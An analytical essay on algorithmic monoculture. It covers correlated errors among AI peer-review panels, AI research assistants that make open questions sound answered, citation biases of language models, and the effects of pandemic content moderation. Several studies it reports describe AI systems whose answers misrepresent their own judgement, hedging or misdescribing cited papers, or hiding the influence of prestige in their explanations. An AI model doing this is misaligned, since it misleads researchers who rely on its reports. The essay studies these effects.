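When many decision-makers rely on one system, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even without such a disaster. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm, which is more accurate than the evaluator and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

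When both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the second candidate on the list, because the first firm has already hired the top one. If the second firm used its own evaluator, it would often get that evaluator's first choice. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either ranking is, under fairly mild conditions, better on average than the second choice on the same ranking. The second firm can therefore benefit from using an independent evaluator, even one that is somewhat less accurate.

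Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than two firms' human evaluators that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their own evaluators.

The proof does not cover every better algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would give the firms the best two candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a different model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare, but it leaves Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model an open question.

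A shared system can improve decisions on average and still shut a few people out everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that when employers share an algorithm, every employer may reject an applicant it ranks low. Someone who submits a correct but unconventional paper is in the same position when five journals share a reviewer. Average decision quality would not reveal this harm, even if the people shut out included the next Wegener.

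### Eight models on one committee

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) tested panels of up to eight AI models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. It compared the panels with human records from four stages of review: the first independent reviews, the authors' replies, the reviewers' discussion, and the decision by the area chair, a senior reviewer.

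Each model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. The eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

The 2.6 in the worked example falls within the range of 2.4 to 3.0, but the two figures measure different things. The formula uses an assumed correlation to calculate how many independent judges of the same kind a panel is equivalent to. Mueller and colleagues measured how well the panel's scores matched human ratings, and then how many human reviewers would match them equally well. Eight weak but independent models could also have performed only as well as three humans. But each of these models did about as well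 as a human on its own, so weakness is unlikely to explain the result, and shared errors are the obvious explanation.

According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. Sharing opinions likewise led the fully connected doctors in Zollman's model to agree without making them more accurate.

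In another part of the study, nine AI systems each acted as area chair. When they read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. That comparison favours the human reviews, because the real area chairs had read them before deciding. A conference's decision is also a poor stand-in for the truth, given how often the paired NeurIPS committees disagreed.

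Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including mixing different models, pointing out the weaknesses that the panel had missed and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. The two goals could conflict, since a model that scored papers at random would be completely independent but its scores would be useless.

The missed weaknesses may matter less than the percentages suggest. Some human criticisms are wrong, and the main count gave the models no credit for problems that only they had noticed. Models can also find many more of the human criticisms when asked repeatedly. In a test on ten papers, Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, found that repeated independent requests covered 44.9% of the issues human reviewers had raised. Discarding duplicates and asking for replacements raised that to 78.7% but took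 3.6 times as many requests. The best 32 criticisms from a pool of 256 would have covered as much as the whole pool, about 79% of the human issues when weighted by seriousness, but automatic selection covered only 40% to 44%. The models could produce most of the human criticisms but could not identify which of their criticisms human reviewers would think worth making.

Adding a different model helps somewhat, though the gain may come from the second model being a stronger reviewer and not from its being different. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, and one review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

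The strongest case for using AI reviewers is to add one to a human panel. Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers repeated each other's points on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human had raised, almost the same as the 25.8% that another human raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart. However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. The first AI reviewer on a panel therefore adds about as much variety as another person would, but the second adds much less. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, which may have increased their overlap by limiting them to the most obvious problems.

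Better design may bring the diversity of AI reviews closer to that of human reviews. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search the literature and question the paper before writing a review, and repeated runs follow different leads. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models specially trained to write reviews. But the score measures only how much the reviews varied, and their errors could still be correlated.

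### Human reviews are becoming more alike

A conference's human reviewers can unintentionally become something like an AI panel if they all consult similar models. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article on using AI in peer review, warns that this makes reviewers' errors "structurally correlated", and editors struggle to detect it because the reviewers use the models privately.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested whether AI-generated reviews are more alike than other reviews. They used all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which detection software had classed as AI-generated. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then compared the lists. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if they were classed as AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise, a small difference.

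The gap was larger when Baumann and colleagues generated new reviews of 60 of the papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

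Similar wording can hide different criticisms, and the reverse. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, therefore used a language model to list the separate problems each review raised and to match those that two reviews of a paper had in common:

overlap = problems raised by both reviews / problems raised by the shorter list

If one reviewer raises eight problems, another raises five, and one problem appears on both lists, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews still raised a little over seven problems each, but a third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12. Overlap also rose at two other AI conferences and at the F1000 and PLOS journals.

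Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited account for part of the rise. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. AI polishing does not seem to explain this, because having a model rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and put them in their own words, which no detector would flag. Gusev's figures do not prove that AI caused the increase. The 2027 figures may also change, because those reviews came from the discussion phase.

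Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, argues that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment can repeat its mistakes and share its blind spots, and that an editor may get better results by giving it to only one of them. Without intervention, AI reviews could also become more alike as models train on earlier ones. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), researchers trained a model on AI-written reviews and found that its ratings became less spread out and its criticisms less varied. They tested one family of models over two rounds of training and do not consider this loss of variety inevitable.

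### Whether shared errors fall on outsiders

Shared errors hurt correct but unconventional claims only if they lead reviewers to underrate unconventional work. A panel whose members all overlook the same statistical mistake will pass bad papers, but it has no special effect on unfamiliar ideas. The best-documented errors are lenient ones. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, GPT gave papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. In one case Newsroom America describes, all nine AI area chairs would have accepted a paper that the conference had rejected.

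Authors can exploit leniency that AI reviewers share. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers without adding new experiments, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriting raised scores from all three reviewing models they tried. Appealing to one human referee's tastes does little to persuade the next, but a trick that works on one model may work on the whole panel, and it may help a wrong theory as easily as a right one.

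Uniform leniency doesn't help outsiders much where places are limited, because papers are then accepted by rank. The evidence that AI reviewers rank unconventional work too low is still thin. It consists mainly of the weak negative correlation between one model's scores and papers' later disruptiveness, which could have other causes. But if such a bias exists and most models share it, a panel offers no protection. If each of eight models takes a point off for unfamiliarity, their average is also a point lower. Mueller and colleagues have released their reviews and code, so someone could sort the 1,404 submissions by how conventional they were and check whether the shared errors favor or penalize unconventional work.

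There is also a good argument that shared errors are easier to repair. Baumann and colleagues defend human review, arguing that its errors are scattered over many people and partly cancel out. But scattered errors are also hard to find, and no editor can retrain thousands of referees. A developer can run one model on thousands of test papers, discover a bias and correct it for every journal that uses the model.

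Developers can find AI reviewers' mistakes most easily when there is an answer key. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants known errors in real papers and checks which ones each AI reviewer catches. Three models then judged whether a review had found a planted error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or above. When similar panels judged whether other criticisms identified real problems, without an answer key, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58. An unconventional claim has no answer key when it first appears, so a bias against such claims is among the hardest for a developer to find.

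A correction can also introduce new errors, and those too reach every user at once. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) warns against treating a model's scores as stable measurements of quality and advises organisers to record which model version they use and check their acceptance thresholds.

Models also differ greatly in strictness. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them. The models' errors can still be correlated, because two reviewers can rank papers in the same order but set different thresholds for acceptance. However, an author whom one model rejects may still get past another, as long as journals do not all use the same one.

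## Research assistants that make open questions sound answered

An AI assistant can influence research before there is a paper to review, when a scientist asks whether a question is still worth pursuing. If the assistant makes an open question sound answered, the scientist may drop it and never write the paper. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading systems for this fault.

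### Accurate judgements and vague answers

The main test used 40 questions from papers that the Conference on Language Modeling accepted in 2026. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new, which is good evidence that the questions had been open. Each system could search for earlier papers, but the search excluded the paper that answered the question.

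Each system answered every question in two sessions. In the first, a researcher about to start a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question, and the system answered as it ordinarily would. In the second, the system received the papers it had found in the first and had to answer yes or no.

Two other AI models then labelled each ordinary answer "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer counted as open only if it stated that nobody had studied the question and described earlier work consistently with that. The reporting gap compares the two sessions:

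reporting gap = % of yes-or-no judgements that were "no" − % of ordinary answers labelled "open"

| System | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

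The ordinary answers rarely claimed that a question had been fully answered. More often they conceded that it was open but described related papers as having mostly answered it. One question was whether a model can use a handful of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6-Sol's ordinary answer was "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each user's history. GPT-6-Sol also judged, from the same evidence, that the question was unstudied.

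A system that called every question unstudied would score 100% on this set, so Zyskind also tested questions that published papers do answer, along with altered versions that no paper seems to answer. The systems' judgements were 89% to 99% accurate with the two kinds weighted equally. They also reported prior study plainly in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers when the answering paper was available, so the vagueness was mostly confined to open questions. The systems could reach the right conclusion from the evidence they had, but their ordinary answers were worded too vaguely to make it clear.

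Using more capable models does not fix this. Among 22 models given the same papers, capability correlated at 0.65 with accurate judgement and at 0.81 with the size of the gap. The second correlation is partly arithmetic, because a weak model that wrongly judges that an open question has been studied has no correct judgement to leave out of its answer. But more capable models were also less likely to say plainly that the conference questions were open.

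### When hedging is reasonable

Uncertainty justifies some hedging, but it does not explain most of the problem. When all the systems received the same list of papers, GPT-6-Astra's estimates of the probability that someone had studied a conference question averaged 25%, so a flat "no" would have overstated its confidence. But in 127 of the 210 cases where a system put this probability at 10% or less, its ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

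The answers' descriptions of individual papers are harder to defend. In 43 cases, an answer to a conference question said that a cited paper answered all or nearly all of the question. In a separate check, GPT-6-Astra judged 34 of these descriptions wrong. That is not a human verdict, but the systems themselves rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked their own claims separately, usually with the full text.

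Closely related work seems to trigger much of the hedging. Zyskind used 40 open questions, each made by changing one or two core parts of a question that a published paper had answered. The six systems were given that paper and three others on the same topic. When only that paper was replaced with another on the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33% across the six systems. For GPT-6-Astra it fell from 70% to 18%, while the model's judgements hardly changed. The effect was much smaller for the Claude models, possibly because they recalled the missing paper. Across all six systems, 81% of answers that named the missing paper were hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

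In a further test with invented questions, ordinary answers implied that 19% of the plausible questions, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 1% of the nonsensical ones had already been studied. An unconventional claim that is unlike anything in print may therefore avoid this problem. A claim that contradicts a well-studied view is more exposed to it, because much of the existing work will be about the same subject.

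Even a plain, accurate answer could discourage a correct but unconventional claim. In 1981, an assistant could have told Barry Marshall that Eddy Palmer had already looked for stomach bacteria and found none, although Palmer's method was too poor to settle the question. Zyskind's test measures whether an assistant accurately reports that someone has studied a question, not whether the earlier study was right.

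### Effects on readers, and a correction

To see how the wording might affect decisions, Zyskind gave 240 of the answers to other AI models and asked whether the researcher should pursue the project. In 84% of cases where the answer did not plainly call the question open, the advice was to explain what the project would add, compared with 23% of cases where it did. Only one response advised dropping the project. The experiment therefore gives little support to the fear that hedging leads researchers to abandon projects, though human researchers might react differently, particularly students choosing between several ideas.

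A simple template corrects this. It states the system's yes-or-no judgement, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the system's own check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. With the template, GPT-6-Astra said plainly that a question was open in 95% of cases, up from 8%. Asking the systems to state their judgement first helped much less. When all six read the same papers, it raised the share of answers that plainly called the question open from 52% to 63%, while the template raised it to 92%.

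Users can get some of the benefit by rewording their questions. When asked which studies had addressed each of 30 open questions and what those studies found, GPT-6-Astra gave plain answers 80% of the time, up from 3%. Of the alternative wordings Zyskind tried, asking directly whether the question was novel produced the largest gaps.

A plainer answer also makes a mistaken judgement more persuasive. When the paper that answered a question was missing from the list and GPT-6-Astra did not remember it, the model identified the question as already studied in only 3 of 14 cases (21%). With the template, most of those researchers would have received an answer that wrongly described their question as open. The template also led one pair of AI readers to advise explaining the project's contribution about as often as before (49% of cases, compared with 52%), and the other pair to do so much less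 often (39%, compared with 70%).

### Which papers assistants recommend

An assistant also influences research by choosing which papers to mention. Experiments on models' memory support the worry that these choices favour highly cited work. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references without searching. About 43% of its roughly 275,000 suggestions matched real publications. Of those, around 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' actual reference lists.

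Famous papers are also easier to recall correctly, so suggestions of obscure papers may be more likely to contain errors and be excluded from the count. But the bias remained when Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's suggestions with only the most cited of each paper's actual references.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models fill the gaps. When the human author had cited a paper to disagree with it or contrast it with other work, the models kept that purpose in only 35% to 51% of cases, and in 12.5% to 31% they turned it into an endorsement. A reader of such text would see less disagreement in the field than there is. The models also favoured popular papers, most strongly when citing work in support of a claim, but they cited the author's own circle less often. Under 2% of each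 model's citations were to work by the paper's authors or their direct collaborators, compared with 7% to 10% of the human citations.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested how a paper's prestige, apart from its content, affects whether AI models recommend it. Eight models chose the best of ten computer-science papers for a query. The researchers then swapped the authors, journals or conferences, and citation counts between prominent and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed 39.2% of their recommendations overall, and the three strongest models changed 22% to 27% of theirs.

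Not all of those changes show a preference for prestige. The models ran at their default settings, which can produce different choices from identical requests, and only 41% of the changes moved towards a paper with higher displayed status. The prominent papers provide better evidence of that preference. They made up 30% of the candidates and received 52% of recommendations when shown with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. Instructions to ignore prestige only partly reduced the changes but made the models much less likely to mention prestige in their explanations, so, as in Zyskind's study, the wording of an answer was a poor guide to the judgement behind it.

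*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models favour some papers over others even when signs of prestige are hidden. The experiment used 120 papers on one machine-learning technique, with invented authors, changed dates and no citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each saw random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten from each set. The tenth of the papers that each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. The models mostly favoured the same papers, which tended to be on core methods, and neglected applied work. Eight human experts showed no detectable shared preference on a subset of the same sets, though one person did most of that work.

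These models tend to favor the same papers, but it is not clear that they favor orthodox ones. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) comes closer to testing this, and reports that models recommended papers that develop existing work over highly disruptive ones. People can also introduce this preference when they select papers. To map opinion on what causes high-temperature superconductivity, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, kept only the most cited tenth of papers from each year. They warn that a mechanism with few papers behind it is not necessarily wrong, but a reader who sees only the resulting map could easily conclude that it is.

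Records of what people read and cite count against any simple claim that AI assistants send everyone to the same famous papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied visits to a large preprint site after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began opening more books and slightly newer, less cited papers. Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing also went on to cite work that was slightly newer and no more highly cited. The data end in June 2024 and cannot prove that AI caused the change. A chatbot that searches the web may find work that a model answering from memory would miss.

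### Whether research topics are narrowing

The best-known evidence of narrowing concerns AI as a research tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

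To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of papers that used AI were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers, and AI use was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. The most likely reason is that AI methods need data, so researchers who use them concentrate on areas with plenty of it.

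That could disadvantage an unconventional claim in a field with little data, but the study offers little evidence about research assistants, because most of the AI in it was older machine learning that scientists used to analyse data, not chatbots that recommend papers. AI papers were also only 0.75% of the total, so a modest difference in their spread could not narrow science as a whole by much. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes AI's net effect on creativity as theoretically ambiguous, because AI can make it easier to search near existing knowledge and harder to search far from it.

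*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to see whether the range of topics had narrowed. The range stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It shrank in computer science, but that decline began long before chatbots and has slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent drop in the biomedical fields after 2022 came largely from standard wording about licences and author contributions, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers filtered that wording out.

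### The feedback loop

A small bias could still grow if models learn from its results. An assistant recommends a well-known paper, authors cite it, and the new citations enter the text that trains the next model. Suppose one of two rival papers has 800 citations and the other has 200. If authors divide 1,000 new citations in the same proportion, the leader keeps its 80% share. But if they follow an assistant that squares the ratio, from 4:1 to 16:1, the leader receives 941 of the new citations and its share rises to 87%. If the next model squares the new ratio, another 1,000 citations raise the share to about 91%. The loop therefore increases the leader's share only if assistants favour highly cited papers more strongly than scientists already do.

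*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that a model's recall of a paper's details improved with the paper's citation count and became almost word-perfect above about 1,000 citations. Algaba and colleagues showed that a model working from memory favours highly cited papers more than human authors do.

There is also evidence that AI suggestions reach print. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 citations to works that do not exist. Looking up those works would have revealed this, so some researchers clearly accept a model's citations without checking them. Nobody knows how many real papers gain citations through unchecked AI suggestions, and Kusumegi and colleagues found no shift towards famous work in the citation records they examined.

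The last link, in which those extra citations make a later model favour the same papers more strongly, is conjecture. Alemohammad and colleagues came nearest to testing it. They had eight models write papers over twelve rounds and added those papers to the pool each time. The models cited a growing share of the real papers they saw, from 33% to 63% on average, but real papers became so rare that their share of all citations fell to 15.6%. The researchers never retrained the models, and being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear again, so the experiment did not test the full loop. The models' shared preferences also largely did not extend to the new papers. The models' citation rates correlated at 0.68 for real papers but only 0.20 for model-written ones.

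## Pandemic moderation: airborne spread and the laboratory-leak hypothesis

During the COVID-19 pandemic, social media platforms filtered claims for billions of people and had to rule on unsettled medical questions. They usually judged claims against a health authority's current position. The authority was wrong about whether the virus spreads through the air and took more than a year to accept that it does. Whether the virus came from a laboratory is still unknown, but Facebook treated part of that question as settled for three and a half months.

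### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

At a press conference on 11 February 2020, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that the new coronavirus was airborne, then took it back. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study of infection control, quotes his apology for using "the military word" when he had meant spread by droplets. On 28 March, WHO's Twitter post *FACT CHECK* (2020) said that the virus was "NOT airborne" and that infected people cough out droplets too heavy to hang in the air. WHO's *Coronavirus* (2020), a press release from the next day, called the claim that the virus was airborne "INCORRECT" and asked readers to help stop misinformation.

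How people should protect themselves depended on how the virus spreads. If it travels in droplets that fall within a metre or so, keeping a distance and washing hands should be enough. If it also travels in aerosols, particles small enough to float, it can build up in a closed room, and people need ventilation and well-fitting masks.

WHO did have evidence against airborne spread. *FACT CHECK* (2020), by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, cites a WHO brief reporting that none of more than 75,400 Chinese cases indicated airborne spread. But Donald Milton, an American aerosol researcher, objected that epidemiologists in the field "cannot tell the difference between droplet transmission and short-range aerosol transmission" (Michigan Public, 2020). If Milton was right, the lack of reported airborne cases was only weak evidence that the virus did not spread through the air.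 Eddy Palmer's search for stomach bacteria had the same weakness.

Other evidence pointed towards airborne spread. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) notes that infections among hospital staff in Wuhan fell dramatically once hospitals took full airborne precautions, and that by early March researchers had found the virus's genetic material on air vents in patients' rooms. In a laboratory study published on 17 March, the virus survived in aerosols for three hours. None of this was conclusive. Even Linsey Marr, an aerosol scientist who later became a prominent critic of WHO, told a fact-checker that month that there was too little evidence to say exactly how the virus spread. It would have been fair to say that airborne spread was not established, but "FACT: NOT airborne" went beyond the evidence, so it counts as suppression.

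### Three months to publish a letter

*Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission*, by Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, describes aerosol scientists' attempt to change WHO's position on airborne spread. Lidia Morawska, who runs an air-quality laboratory in Brisbane, sent WHO a petition from 36 experts on 1 April 2020. WHO held a tense conference call with them two days later. On 16 April it replied in writing that airborne spread was "predominantly opportunistic and mainly limited to aerosol generating procedures", such as putting a tube down a patient's throat.

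Journals were also hard to persuade. Morawska and a Chinese colleague had already submitted a commentary to two leading journals. An editor declined it on 1 April on the grounds that the authorities already acknowledged the possibility of long-distance airborne spread. WHO had publicly denied it four days earlier. Two more journals rejected a longer version of the petition. A reviewer for the second complained that it "raises fear" and argued that cases were falling in many countries that had taken no measures against airborne spread. That argument was weak because keeping people apart reduces infection whether or not the virus is airborne.

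*Clinical Infectious Diseases* published the letter on 6 July, with the support of 239 scientists. WHO responded the next day. Its technical lead for infection control, quoted in WHYY's *WHO*, called the evidence "emerging" but "not definitive". WHO then changed its position in stages, most of which Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, set out:

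| Date | WHO's public position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible, especially in crowded and poorly ventilated places |
| November 2020 | Recommends ventilation without explaining the change |
| April 2021 | Spread through aerosols is important (the text avoids the word "airborne") |
| December 2021 | Airborne spread is important at both short and long range |

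The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also changed its position. On 18 September 2020 it listed aerosols among the common forms of spread, and three days later withdrew the change as an error. Science Feedback corrected a video whose presenter took the withdrawal as confirmation that the virus was never airborne and masks were unnecessary. The CDC accepted the importance of aerosols in May 2021. That year Wang et al., in *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, concluded that inhaling aerosols may be the main way the virus spreads.

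### An old mistake about droplets

WHO and the CDC had drawn the line between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Randall and colleagues searched for the origin of that figure. In 1934 the engineer William Wells had calculated that particles bigger than about 100 microns reach the ground before they dry out, while smaller ones dry out and stay in the air. The 5-micron figure came from later research on industrial dust, which found that only particles smaller than that reach the deepest part of the lungs. Tuberculosis has to get that far to infect someone, and in the 1960s it was the only disease that doctors widely accepted as airborne. People seem to have confused the particle size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air.

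This large error put every particle between 5 and 100 microns in the wrong category. According to Randall and colleagues, a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air. Particles this small fall at a speed proportional to the square of their diameter, so a 100-micron particle falls roughly 400 times as fast and lands in about five seconds.

Jimenez and colleagues trace a second mistake to Charles Chapin, an American health official who published an influential book on infection in 1910. Chapin saw that people mostly catch diseases from those close to them and took this as a sign that droplets, not air, carry the germs. During the Second World War, researchers thinned out crowded barracks, found that illness fell, and again credited droplets. Several generations of specialists treated infection at close range as decisive evidence. But aerosols are also thickest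 near the person breathing them out, as smoke is near a smoker. Infection at close range is therefore about equally likely under either theory, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is near 1 and the observation should hardly change anyone's mind.

They also demanded much stronger proof of airborne spread than of spread by droplets. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, researchers piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. Nobody had run a comparable test for the diseases that doctors attributed to droplets.

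Many who wrote these histories had also signed the petition, so they had an interest in showing that WHO's position rested on a blunder. But WHO has since conceded much of their case. Its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier "based on the available evidence", according to The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error*. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) abandons any size limit between droplets and aerosols and describes inhaled infection as airborne at any distance. It leaves changes to infection-control guidance for later.

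### What happened to posts about airborne spread

Fact-checkers working with Facebook rated some posts about airborne spread false. The best-documented example is a graphic that spread in late March 2020, which said COVID-19 was "confirmed as airborne", stayed in the air for eight hours, and required everyone to wear a mask everywhere. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated it False after Facebook's misinformation programme flagged it (Putterman, 2020, *Post saying new coronavirus stays in the air for 8 hours*). In the Philippines, Rappler also rated it false, relying mainly on WHO to address the claim that the virus was "confirmed" to be airborne. Facebook's monitoring tool had found at least six posts with the graphic.

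These verdicts are partly defensible. Nobody had confirmed airborne spread, the eight-hour figure had no basis, and no general mask requirement existed. PolitiFact also conceded in its article that the virus might be more airborne than experts had first believed. But a warning label includes little of this detail, and someone who saw "False" on the graphic would probably have concluded that the virus was not airborne.

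Facebook's policy at the time was to put warnings on posts that fact-checkers rated false and show them to fewer people, so it very probably did both to copies of this graphic, which exaggerated the claim that the virus was airborne. Facebook's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020) explains that the company also removed claims that could cause imminent physical harm, and updated its list of these on guidance from WHO and other health authorities. The examples it gave included false cures and the claim that physical distancing doesn't work, but not airborne spread. This evidence does not show that Facebook deleted posts for calling the virus airborne.

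Fact-checkers' verdicts changed with WHO's position. In April 2020, VERA Files ruled that the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, needed to add context after he called the virus airborne while urging people to stay at home. WHO had shifted its position by late July, when VERA Files examined a similar claim in *No, WHO did NOT say the COVID-19 virus is airborne* and objected only to its eight-hour figure.

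### How one verdict reached thousands of posts

Human fact-checkers cannot read every post, so Facebook automated part of the work. According to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), once a fact-checker rates an item false, software searches for duplicates, and Facebook labels them and reduces their distribution. In April 2020, about 7,500 articles by fact-checkers led to warnings on about 50 million posts, or roughly 6,700 posts per article. Facebook also reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post.

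This multiplies wrong verdicts as efficiently as correct ones. If 1% of those 7,500 articles had been wrong, and each had applied to an average number of posts, Facebook would have put false warnings on about 500,000 posts in a month. Independent fact-checkers might have caught some of the errors, but fact-checkers who all consult WHO tend to make the same errors, as AI reviewers do.

The Oversight Board, which Facebook's parent company Meta set up to review its decisions, found that when Meta removed COVID-19 claims as false and likely to cause imminent physical harm, it relied exclusively on public health authorities for those judgments. Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation from Facebook and Instagram and restored 1.3 million of them, about 5%, after appeals.

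That 5% does not measure how often the banned claims were true. A user could win an appeal by showing that a post did not make a banned claim, for example because it was a joke or a news report. A user who made a banned claim with good evidence would presumably have lost, since the authorities had already decided it was false. The figure also omits everyone who never appealed.

### The ban on calling the virus man-made

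On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and other health organisations, Facebook added several "debunked" claims to its removal list, including the claim that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured". It warned that it might remove groups and accounts that kept sharing such claims. On 26 May, it lifted the ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

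Facebook banned the claim that the virus was manufactured, which is narrower than the laboratory-leak hypothesis. A laboratory could also have accidentally released a natural virus that its staff had collected from bats. Facebook's announcement does not explain how moderators treated posts about such an accident. PolitiFact had gone further than Facebook's ban, reporting in September 2020 that health authorities had repeatedly said the virus did not come from a laboratory. In May 2021 it revised this to say that the assertion was "now more widely disputed", according to Inquirer's *Facebook reverses course, won’t ban lab virus theory*.

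During those 107 days, experts and officials became less confident that the virus had not come from a laboratory. No discovery showed that it had, and Facebook did not say that one did. If a fair reading of the evidence had made a man-made virus 10% likely, an article could properly have called the claim unlikely, but calling it debunked and deleting it would have required a probability much closer to zero.

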